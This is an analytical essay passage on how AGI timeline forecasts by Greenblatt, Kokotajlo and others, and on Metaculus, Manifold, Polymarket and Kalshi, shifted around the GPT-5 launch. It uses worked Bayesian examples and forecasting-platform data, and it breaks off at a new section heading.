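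He saw a reasonable case that 2025 should have raised his probability for 2033. AI progress might have followed an S-curve that flattened soon after GPT-4, and growth at or somewhat above the trend in 2025 was evidence against this and for fairly fast progress continuing longer. But he gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress. He also saw signs of diminishing returns. Pretraining seemed to be bringing smaller gains than before, and OpenAI had apparently not built GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model. Gains from reinforcement learning on the same base model might run out too, and companies had not been scaling it up for long enough to tell.

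This is a sound way to revise a forecast, but the size of the revision is less reliable because the January figures it starts from are not very firm. Greenblatt later described the change as about two years throughout, with his median moving from around January 2032 to January 2034 and his 25th percentile from July 2028 to July 2030. He added that he had partly reconstructed the earlier numbers, and they don't quite match his August post, where he gave a start-of-year median of 2033. When he described the change, he also gave a median of January 2032 for a lower milestone, AI that speeds up AI research as much as if a company's employees all ran ten times faster. The two-year gap between the milestones is as large as his revision.

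### Where Kokotajlo disagreed

That same month, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2028 to the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes his announcement, in which he recommended Greenblatt's post and agreed with its direction. He also said the two had talked about timelines the day before, so their revisions are not independent evidence. If "2028" means mid-2028, as the group reads such statements, he moved his median by 18 months.

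After both had revised their forecasts, Kokotajlo still expected AGI about four years before Greenblatt expected the full automation of AI research, which is if anything an easier milestone. Greenblatt attributed the difference mainly to two disagreements.

Kokotajlo saw about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would halve the average doubling time, from 170 days to 85, before AI could do one-month tasks at 80% reliability. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. At the faster rate, AI would reach that level in August 2027 instead of August 2029.

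Greenblatt agreed that growth in the time horizon would probably accelerate eventually. But the horizon had already doubled many times, and a plain exponential still fitted well and was the simpler hypothesis. METR had compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Greenblatt also thought that people's skills become fully general only at tasks of a few months. Someone who can manage a project that long can probably manage one lasting years, but someone who can do a week's work can't necessarily manage a longer project. He expected AI's skills to become general at longer tasks than people's do, so most of the acceleration would come after AI could do one-month tasks.

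One LessWrong reader added that a two-month doubling time is hard to imagine, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and an AI learning to do eight-month tasks might take more than two months to finish one attempt. This is a good point, but it has less force if AI agents remain several times faster than people.

GPT-5 did little to settle whether AI progress was accelerating. Readers noticed that the accelerating line on a graph shared with *AI 2027* had AI completing tasks that take people four hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2025. That was almost ten times the task length GPT-5 could handle at the same reliability. The *AI 2027* team replied that the graph simplified its forecasting model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's own runs in which progress accelerated.

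Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long it would take to get from AI that can do one-month benchmark tasks to automated research engineering. Greenblatt's median was around two years, and Kokotajlo evidently expected a shorter gap. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives some support to Greenblatt's caution. It describes a small follow-up to METR's trial with experienced developers, in which an AI agent attempted some of the same real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review, so an AI could do very well on automatically scored tasks and still be a long way from replacing an engineer.

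This second disagreement probably explains more of the difference between their dates. If a path saves two years, making it 20 or 25 percentage points more likely brings the average date forward by only five or six months. A shorter gap after one-month tasks brings the date forward on every path.

### Who else revised, and who did not

Eli Lifland, who had moved his forecast to 2033 in July, did not change it again in August. Other people in and around AI safety also saw little reason to revise theirs. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought that OpenAI had overhyped GPT-5 and mishandled the launch, but that the model was roughly where the trend predicted. He called it "not much of an update" and added that the trend itself was "pretty nuts". Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also placed GPT-5 squarely on METR's exponential trend.

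Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Miles with approval in September. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he gave 2031 as his own date, "loosely held", and said he had not put much effort into choosing it. He was willing to assume that AGI would not arrive in 2026, but not that it would not arrive in 2027, and he considered medians from 2028 to 2040 or later defensible. The forecaster Peter Wildeford suggested a range of 4 to 15 years in an exchange with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models. Marcus replied that they might agree on 8 to 15. Neither Mowshowitz nor Wildeford presented his figures as a revision, so their September views don't show whether GPT-5 had changed their forecasts.

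In response to Mowshowitz's post, Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer on AI alignment, said that rapid progress in AI was indisputable. Yet he was surer than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI, and he put the total probability that they would transform or destroy the world at about 20%. For someone with that view, another data point on METR's trend is not evidence that AGI is near. Greenblatt's method depends on the opposite assumption, that a system able to do long enough programming tasks will be most of the way to automating AI research.

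Some people shortened their timelines. One commenter on Greenblatt's August post argued that a merely incremental GPT-5 would encourage Meta, xAI and others to compete for the lead, and that the extra money would bring AGI sooner. Another had believed that language models were insufficient, but saw how well GPT-5 did at hacking and came to think that enough research might make them sufficient. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a summary of early reactions on X posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that some people lengthened their timelines. These scattered reports can't show how common either change was. People who change their minds are also more likely to write about it, which makes revisions look more widespread than they were.

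Greenblatt thought the exact dates got more attention than they deserved. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, he argued that a median of 15 years instead of six should not greatly change what people do, because AGI within ten years would be likely enough in either case to justify strong action. He thought that going from a 20% to a 50% chance of full automation within three years should make a difference. By that standard, the more important of his two August changes was the drop in his probability for 2029 from 25% to 15%.

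One commenter on Mowshowitz's post disagreed, at least about the longer run. Funders had told him they would not support his work on human genetic enhancement because AGI was coming too soon for it to matter. Such work takes decades to produce results, so the difference between a 40% and a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years matters a great deal to those funders.

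## Whether one model launch should change a forecast

A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into the release of a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted a model cheap enough to put pressure on Anthropic, or might have preferred not to alarm the public while it developed better models. Greenblatt replied that most of his August revision did not come from GPT-5. He admitted that a title about "2025 as of GPT-5" might have been more accurate.

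Many people treated the launch of GPT-5 itself as evidence of a slowdown. Gary Marcus wrote that AI had reached "a point of diminishing returns". The journalist who wrote Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* first called the model a "surprisingly incremental release", then decided within a day that this was too hasty. How far a launch should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand, and on whether the result reflects the state of AI or only one company's choice of product.

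### On trend, but on which trend?

In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence* (Wildeford, 2025), Peter Wildeford reported that his model had forecast a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Wildeford concluded that AI was moving "exactly as fast as I thought before" and kept his AGI median at 2033. Steve Newman had drafted a long list of thoughts about the path to AGI before the launch, and he wrote in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that GPT-5 had not led him to change any of them.

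People who called GPT-5 "on trend" had different trends in mind. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called it "somewhat above-trend", although it fell short of Wildeford's prediction. Starting from o3's 92 minutes, the time horizon would have reached about 2 hours 13 minutes by GPT-5's release date if it doubled every seven months, and 2 hours 55 minutes if it doubled every four. Anyone whose early AGI date relied on the four-month rate therefore had a weak reason to move it later. If METR's measurement error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, METR's result for GPT-5 was only about 1.2 times as likely on the slower path as on the faster one. A true horizon of six hours, Greenblatt's threshold for a large jump, would have made that result roughly 20 times less likely than either path would.

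Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view without the arithmetic. In *GPT-5s Are Alive* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he called the launch "strong evidence against very rapid scenarios in particular" and weak evidence for slower progress in general. Wildeford agreed about the rapid scenarios. He wrote that "GPT-5 should have leapt" if reinforcement learning had been producing the extremely fast progress some people expected after o3. He said that GPT-5 ruled out such progress, which is too strong if OpenAI had much better unreleased models.

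The gap between Wildeford's prediction and METR's result was 21%, too small to support any conclusion. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later correction to the statistical method that alone lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. GPT-5 also made fewer false statements than o3, and Mowshowitz thought this could account for the whole improvement in its time horizon, with little gain in underlying ability. That would make GPT-5 less impressive as research, but it matters less for timelines, because an AI that makes fewer mistakes can finish longer tasks.

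### What OpenAI chose to build

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had mainly pushed for "real-world utility and mass accessibility/affordability". He later explained that OpenAI could have made "another giant model" but lacked the chips to serve it to many of the people who would want it, so it tried to keep down the cost of running GPT-5. Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the model before, but that GPT-5 had not. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so a cheaper and more reliable model was worth more to most of them than a smarter one.

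OpenAI had also indicated that GPT-5 would not be its most capable model. In July it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that ability for "many months". GPT-5 could therefore be a modest improvement even if the company was making fast progress internally.

A commenter on *Notes and updates on GPT-5* thought this argument missed the point because it did not explain why OpenAI had not built a much larger model. The commenter said the company had tried for two years, at enormous cost, and failed, which "warrants a significant update". Someone replied that OpenAI had better models in-house and that the computing power for a much larger one was not yet available.

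The commenter had a point. According to Wildeford, OpenAI was rumoured to have considered the name GPT-5 for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but to have judged that none of them was good enough. But GPT-4.5, the largest of the three, came out in February 2025, and forecasters should have taken that disappointment into account then. Mowshowitz thought forecasters should revise only slightly after the launch, but he insisted that they had to count OpenAI's choice to release a refinement as evidence.

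### Why the step looked small

OpenAI released only one major model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025, when o3 came out, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. By August, people had grown used to most of that improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared each generation's scores on the important benchmarks of its time and found large gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that companies across the industry release models so often that each step looks small.

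The name GPT-5 made the comparison worse. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI needed to release something called GPT-5 but had nothing that could meet the expectations for it, so it gave the name to a relaunch of the ChatGPT product. Altman had said in February that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of the company's existing technology, including o3, so anyone who had taken that announcement seriously learned little about OpenAI's plans from the August launch.

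*GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (Mowshowitz, 2025) compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the panic in January 2025 over r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mowshowitz thought r1 was good but well behind the best American models. A misleadingly low cost estimate, a pleasant app and lucky timing made it look like a breakthrough. GPT-5, by contrast, was unlucky, because a fault on launch day sent many questions to its weaker version. Mowshowitz feared officials in Washington would conclude they could ignore AGI.

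OpenAI is also only one company. The commentator Daniel Eth suggested that if a rival soon released something better, people might stop saying that AI had hit a wall and start saying that OpenAI had lost its lead. But rival models give little reason to discount GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page gives it 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the highest score at the time, ahead of 147 for xAI's best recent model and 145 for Google's. It was therefore a fair measure of what the public could use. Its score also fit the index's trend. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year from September 2024, when o1-mini scored 137, and this rate gives about 149 by the day of the launch.

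### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster starts 2025 with a 25% chance that AI is in a "fast" scenario, in which companies soon make large jumps in ability. She thinks a modest GPT-5 has a 70% chance in that scenario, because OpenAI might aim for low cost even if its research is going very well, and an 85% chance otherwise. After a modest launch, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fast}\mid\text{modest}) = \frac{0.25\times0.70}{0.25\times0.70+0.75\times0.85}\approx 0.22$$

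Eight months without a large jump from any company are stronger evidence than a single modest launch, which can have many causes. If large jumps are coming soon, some company should probably have made one by August. She puts the chance of seeing no jump in those eight months at 40% in the fast scenario and 85% otherwise.

| What she sees | Chance if fast | Chance otherwise | Her chance of "fast" afterwards |
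|---|---|---|---|
| A modest GPT-5 | 70% | 85% | 22% |
| An impressive GPT-5 | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Eight months without a jump | 40% | 85% | 14% |
| A jump within eight months | 60% | 15% | 57% |

She should count the launch only once, because it is part of the eight months. If the launch is equally strong evidence whatever happened earlier in the year, a forecaster who had revised steadily would have been at 16% the day before GPT-5 came out and at 14% afterward. A forecaster who had not revised since January should also go to 14%, and would then appear to have cut her estimate by 11 points because of one model. Greenblatt's reply to his reader makes sense for the same reason, particularly since he had worried in July that he was relying on old beliefs.

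The example also shows how much evidence a large revision needs. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of Greenblatt's forecast, that full automation of AI research by 2029 has a 60% chance in the fast scenario and 13% otherwise. The modest launch alone lowers the overall chance from 25% to 23%, and the eight months without a jump lower it to 19%. To reach Greenblatt's 15% from this evidence alone, the forecaster would have to believe that a fast scenario had only about an 11% chance of going eight months without a jump, which is a confident claim about how soon fast progress must become visible. Greenblatt had other reasons for his revision, including signs of diminishing returns, but someone less sure than he was that a jump would have come by August should have revised less.

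People tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, according to laboratory experiments and data from betting and financial markets in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021). Someone with that habit would make too much of the GPT-5 launch and too little of the eight months. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters in a long-running tournament made frequent, small revisions. According to Scientific American, forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training revised in smaller, more frequent steps and became more accurate. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics and had answers within months or a few years, and nobody has shown that the same habit improves forecasts of AGI.

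### Why the same result moves people differently

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought GPT-5 should be only a "tiny update" against short timelines. OpenAI had apparently not used a larger base model, perhaps because pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains, the next scale-up was taking longer than planned, or most customers did not need a larger model. A stall in pretraining would delay AGI only if AGI required better base models. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to the stall and a 50% chance to that requirement, and treats them as independent, would put the chance of such a delay at 25%. Hobbhahn had little to revise because his own short timelines relied mostly on reinforcement learning.

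*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a LessWrong post from before the launch, argues that people should lengthen their timelines considerably if they had expected AGI soon mainly because larger models kept getting better, and now believe that this has stopped. It does not recommend returning all the way to earlier beliefs, because reasoning models and better algorithms turned out to be more powerful than expected. This argument is compatible with Hobbhahn's, since he and the people the post addresses had different reasons for their dates. But evidence about pretraining had been accumulating since GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, so those people should have made most of that revision before August.

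A result that matches a forecaster's prediction can still change her forecast. One of Wildeford's readers argued that it should make her distribution narrower while leaving its mean alone. As the mean of a timeline usually comes after the median, narrowing the distribution would then push the median later. For a lognormal distribution with spread *σ*,

$$\text{median} = \text{mean}\times e^{-\sigma^2/2}$$

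If the mean is 12 years away and *σ* falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the median moves from 8.7 years away to 9.4. But a particular result can also change a forecaster's mean, which has to stay the same only on average across all the results she might have seen. If she had feared that AI would soon reach a plateau, continued growth makes her very late dates less likely, and both her mean and her median may move earlier. If she had expected a leap, the same result makes her very early dates less likely and moves her median later. Wildeford had expected roughly what happened, so it was reasonable for him to keep his median the same.

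### When a release impresses

The same reasoning applies to a release that exceeds expectations. In the invented example, an impressive GPT-5 would have raised the chance of a fast scenario by 15 points, from 25% to 40%, while a modest one lowered it by less than four points. The revisions differ in size because the forecaster thought a modest launch more than four times as likely as an impressive one. They cancel out when weighted by their chances, so the difference does not show a bias towards short timelines.

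A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by their probability. Bayesians call this conservation of expected evidence. She can still expect to revise in one direction most of the time, as long as the rarer revisions in the other direction are large enough to compensate. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 42% and thinks there is an 80% probability that her estimate will rise once GPT-6 comes out. For her current estimate to be coherent, the fall in the other 20% of cases must be four times as large as the rise. A run of small moves towards later AGI dates, followed by one large move back, can therefore be rational.

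An impressive release can mislead in the same ways as a disappointing one. A company may spend more computing power on each answer or choose benchmarks that suit its model. A model can also get more attention than its abilities deserve, as r1 did. Wildeford recalled that o3's results in December 2024 were far better than people had anticipated, but that the model itself was slow to come out and disappointing by comparison. Anyone who shortened their timeline because of that demonstration could not consistently dismiss GPT-5 as only one model.

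In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned out much better than Ajeya Cotra had expected. She raised her guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100, a change of two doublings, but barely changed her estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by then. She had put that chance at 10% in January, other forecasters had told her this seemed a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. She learned a lot from the release about how well AI could write software, but she thought that automating AI research would also take judgment and creativity, in which AI still seemed worse than human researchers.

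## What Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi showed around the GPT-5 launch

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo gave reasons when they moved their dates in August 2025. Forecasting platforms mostly publish a number without reasons, but many more people contribute to it, and anyone can look up how it changed. These forecasts cover very different events and involve very different stakes.

| Platform | What people forecast | What settles it | Stakes |
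|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The date of the first "general AI" system | Four tests | Points, no money |
| Manifold | The year in which AI can pass a demanding Turing test | The site's judgment, with suggested criteria | Play money |
| Polymarket | The company with the best model at the end of August 2025 | A score on a public leaderboard | Real money |
| Polymarket and Kalshi | Whether OpenAI announces AGI in a given year | A statement by the company | Real money |

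In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In spring 2025, a trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* linked to an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4.5 to act human, and participants picked it as the real person 73% of the time. This result did not settle any of the AGI forecasts, which require much stricter tests.

### Metaculus's four tests

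The best-known number comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on which about 1,900 people had made forecasts by December 2026. The question resolves, meaning that the site declares the answer, once someone publicly announces a single software system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants
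- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- score at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge
- solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt

According to the copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the Turing test and the model car task each require only one demonstration.

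80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do remote office work or help with research years before any robot could build the car. It also considers the definition too lax, since a system could pass all four tests without being able to make scientific discoveries or do most remote jobs. On a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that whatever passes the tests will fall short of AGI. Only seven people traded on it, and its creator will resolve it using their own judgment of what AGI is.

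The model-car test, which requires a robot, may account for several years of the forecast. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years earlier than the median for passing all four tests. Language models were already close to the required MMLU score by then, so the model-car test is the most likely reason for the gap. However, only 175 people had answered the Turing-test question, and they may have been more optimistic than the people who forecast all four tests.

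### The median from 2024 to 2026

Published accounts disagree about how much the Metaculus community forecast changed in 2025, mainly because they start from different dates. The table lists the readings in chronological order.

| Date of reading | Median date for general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
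| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The figures for the start of 2025 and for January 2026 come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), which describes the change between them as a 2.5-year extension. The February and March 2026 figures come from copies of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki, and the rest come directly from Metaculus. 80,000 Hours reports a two-year rise, from 2031 to 2033.

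Both accounts start before the median reached its low point. It was still falling in the first weeks of 2025, after OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024. Between February 2025 and January 2026, it moved three years and seven months later. The crowd had therefore shortened its forecast by well over a year before lengthening it, much as Wiblin says the AI industry did.

Some of the lengthening came simply from time passing without AGI. For a forecaster who learns nothing else, the new median is the date *m* for which

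$$F(m) = \frac{1+F(s)}{2}$$

where *F*(*t*) is the chance she used to give AGI by date *t*, and *s* is today. In February 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. A smooth curve through those dates and the median gives about a 10% chance of general AI by the end of October 2025. Removing that 10% moves the median to what used to be the 55th percentile, about a year later. The actual move was three years and two months. Few people can really have thought there was a 10% chance of a car-building AI within eight months, so the passage of time probably explains less than a third of it.

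The same calculation makes the 2026 reversal look larger. By December 2026 the median was back at April 2030, where it had been in February 2025. A forecaster who had learned nothing in those 22 months would have had to move her median to about 2033, about three years later than the crowd's. The fastest change in the table came in early 2026, when the median moved seven months earlier in 17 days.

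### Whether the crowd reacted in August

The February and October readings are too far apart to show the effect of the GPT-5 launch, but a related Metaculus question has readings closer to it. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets an easier standard that does not require a robot. On 18 July 2025, three weeks before the launch, the median forecast was 2 May 2027, with a 25% chance by 28 December 2025. By 30 October, the median had moved to 17 October 2027.

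The forecast moved five and a half months later in three and a half months. Because forecasters had put so much probability on the last months of 2025, the formula above gives a shift of at least six months from the passage of time alone. They don't seem to have become any more pessimistic, although two readings aren't enough to rule out a jump in August that they later reversed.

Many people forecast once and never return, so their old forecasts could also hide a reaction. Metaculus allows for this by giving recent forecasts more weight. As a rule of thumb, the median can shift substantially after about √*n* new forecasts, where *n* is the number of people who have already made one. The weakly general AI question had 1,700 forecasters, so about 41 new forecasts could have been enough, and the median could have jumped within days if regular users had changed their minds.

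Another question avoids the problem of passing time because people forecast an interval and not a date. On Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), they estimate the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. If GPT-5 had persuaded them that progress was running into diminishing returns, this interval should have grown. The median rose only from 29.9 months in July to 32.6 in late October, which is a tiny change given that the middle half of the July distribution ran from 8 months to 10 years.

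Forecasts on the Turing test also changed little in the weeks after the launch. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a strict Turing test by 2029. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), the chance that Kurzweil would win was 85% in both September and October. The median date for the long, adversarial test moved from 11 April to 10 May 2029. Each question gained only one forecaster in that time.

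These readings suggest that Metaculus forecasters lengthened their timelines gradually over most of 2025. They were still lengthening them in January 2026, almost six months after the GPT-5 launch. This fits Greenblatt's account of his own revision, which he attributed more to many months without large jumps than to GPT-5.

### Manifold's AGI markets

Manifold's AI page has a clock that counts down to AGI. The date comes from *AGI When?*, a Manifold market that resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". About 1,100 people have traded on it. The expected year was 2031 in April 2025 and 2034 a month later, well before GPT-5 launched. It had moved to 2038 by March 2026 and to 2046 by May.

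The expected year is a mean, so a small change in the chance of very late dates can move it by years. Its shift therefore doesn't show that traders had become 15 years more pessimistic. This market's date moved eight years later between March and May 2026, though METR's measurements gave no reason for such a change. Traders also have little to gain from correcting a market that may not resolve for decades. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

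Manifold's copy of Metaculus's general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had very little trading, and its forecast barely changed. The expected year was 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 a year later, when the market still had 23 traders. Over the same period, the Metaculus median for the same four tests moved by years in one direction and then started to move back.

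Manifold and Metaculus also disagreed sharply about Kurzweil's bet. In November 2025 Manifold's traders gave a 52% chance that AI would pass the bet's test by the end of 2029, according to a list of related markets beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Metaculus had just given 85%. The event and the deadline were the same, so the 33-point gap must come from differences in who was forecasting, how they read the rules, or how each site turns opinions into a number. The gap is much larger than any change on either site around the GPT-5 launch.

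One Manifold market was meant to measure the effect of GPT-5 directly. It would resolve Yes if Manifold's odds on Kurzweil's bet were higher about a month after the launch than at midnight before it, even by a fraction of a percentage point, and No otherwise. In October 2025, this market had Yes at 9%. The comparison should have been over by then, so the low price suggests that the odds on Kurzweil's bet had not risen. It does not show whether they fell or by how much, since the market would also resolve No if they stayed the same. By May 2026 the market was still unresolved, with Yes at 11% and 46 traders. Its creator had warned that someone might spend 1,000 units of play money to push the odds up for the occasion.

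Another Manifold market, *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025), opened shortly after *AI 2027* came out. It would resolve Yes if Daniel Kokotajlo publicly said that models released after 3 April had lengthened his timeline. A "slight" influence would count, but "just barely" would not. In November, in a reply about one of OpenAI's coding models, he wrote that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and "now they are a bit longer still". One trader thought this met the criteria, though Kokotajlo had not clearly attributed the change to the new models. By December the market had 20 traders and Yes was priced at 90%. They were betting on how he would explain a revision he had already announced in August, so the price contains no information about AGI beyond his own forecast.

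Some Manifold traders could not be sure who would settle their bets, because the creator of the site's yearly AGI markets, such as the one for 2026, deleted their account in early 2025. Users then discussed tying the markets to the result of *AGI When?*.

### Polymarket's bet on the best model

The market that moved most visibly at the launch was on Polymarket, where traders bet real money on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August 2025. OpenAI's price fell after the company presented GPT-5, and Google won. People who already thought the launch was a failure could easily take this as confirmation.

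*Which company has best AI model end of August?*, a copy of the market on the trading site Accrue, sets out a narrow bet. The winner would be the company whose model had the highest score on Chatbot Arena at noon, New York time, on 31 August. Visitors to that leaderboard compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The market used scores with "style control" off, meaning without the leaderboard's correction for length and formatting, so a model that wrote plainer, shorter answers could lose to one that was no more capable. A tie would go to the company that came first in alphabetical order, so Google would beat OpenAI.

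Trading volume was about $7.5 million, so the price was probably a good estimate of who would lead the leaderboard. But a ranking only compares companies with one another. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all doubled their rate of progress that summer, their order and the prices could have stayed the same. Traders who expected AGI in 2027 would have had no reason to bet differently from those who expected it in 2060.

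### Contracts on an announcement of AGI

Polymarket and Kalshi also offer contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has created AGI. In early 2025 the odds of an announcement that year were 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. OpenAI made no such announcement. In December 2025 the two sites' odds for an announcement during 2026 were between 11% and 15%, according to The Information.

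Of all the real-money prices, this one fits best with a loss of confidence during 2025, because traders were pricing the same kind of event about a year ahead each time. But OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it, to attract customers or investors, or build it without saying so, since an announcement might affect its contract with Microsoft. Another company could also build AGI first. The Information noted that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite.

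Suppose a trader gives OpenAI a 5% chance of building AGI during the year and a 60% chance of announcing it if it does. She also gives an 8% chance that the company will make the claim without having AGI. Her probability of an announcement is

$$0.05\times0.60 + 0.95\times0.08 \approx 0.11$$

The possibility of a false announcement accounts for more than two-thirds of that. If she later decides that OpenAI has become more careful with its language, she might cut the 8% to 3%. Her price would then fall by almost half, even though her view of AGI hadn't changed. The fall from about 25% to 11–15% could reflect lower expectations for the technology, a better understanding of how OpenAI talks, or both.

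Employees may also know about an announcement in advance. The Information reported that AI companies were trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Insiders could make prices on a product launch more accurate, but nobody inside OpenAI in 2025 could have known when AGI would arrive.

### How far to trust a distant date

Discounting can separate market prices from what traders believe. If *d* is what traders will pay today for a certain dollar on the settlement date, and they all believe the probability is *p*, then none of them has a reason to trade as long as the price *q* satisfies

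$$p\,d \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1-(1-p)\,d$$

Traders can expect to gain by buying Yes when the price is below this range, or No when it is above. If money earns 4% elsewhere, the range is about 18 cents wide for a five-year contract but only 4 cents wide for a one-year contract. A price of 11 cents on a one-year contract is consistent with traders agreeing on any probability between 7% and 11%, so discounting can't explain why the announcement contracts fell by about half. Discounting is a much bigger problem for markets that run to 2030 or beyond, unless the site pays interest.

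Metaculus avoids this because its users don't tie up money, but they also lose nothing by leaving an old forecast in place. The question's four tests stay the same, so a change in the median can be informative even if the tests define AGI poorly. Wiblin used the median this way, and thought its move during 2025 fairly reflected the mood in the AI industry. This argument weakens as AI gets close to passing the written tests, because the forecast then depends increasingly on robotics.

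*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a discussion of what to use as a milestone in place of a Turing test. One suggestion is the first year in which the world uses 30% more energy than in any earlier year. That would be hard to fake and would matter more than a conversation with a judge. But economic effects will probably lag behind what the best AI can do, so dangerous systems could exist well before energy use rose that much.

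The choice of forecasters matters at least as much as the milestone. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its own panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and successful forecasters. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted that April and May, the experts' median forecast was that AGI would arrive by 2050, at least 17 years later than the Metaculus medians that spring. The survey counted AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panel agreed that it had. That might take longer than passing Metaculus's four fixed tests, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

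The panel is more useful for showing the direction of change, because many of the same people had answered in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the share of these experts who thought AI would most likely turn out to be "the technology of the century" had risen from 38% to 53% by the spring of 2026. Superforecasters' views shifted in the same direction. So the panel had also come to expect more from AI, although its forecast dates were much later than the Metaculus crowd's.

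Agreement between the platforms is weaker evidence than it looks, because their users read the same things. In December 2026 the Metaculus page listed the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, from 10 November, among the "key factors" behind its own. A forecaster who defers to Kokotajlo and Lifland adds little to what they have already published, and if Kokotajlo and Lifland then cite Metaculus in support, they are partly citing themselves. The list is also not a reliable guide to the crowd's reasoning, since it labels a collapse in AI funding as hastening AGI and reliable AI agents as delaying it. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* describes a site that plots Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi forecasts together. Three of the site's five lines are dates or odds for passing a Turing test, so those forecasts overlap heavily.

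Long-range AGI forecasts can't be checked yet, but the same crowds also answer questions that resolve within months. On Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), the final median was 12 August 2025, five days after the actual release. That question was easy by the end because rumours were widespread. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was harder. By October 2025, its 17 traders thought the longest 50% time horizon would most likely be 8 to 12 hours, and gave only a 39% chance of 12 hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours by March 2026, five months before the deadline. Such a market is little help in predicting when AGI will come, but its traders can see within a year that they underestimated progress.

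## What the heads of AI companies said about AGI dates

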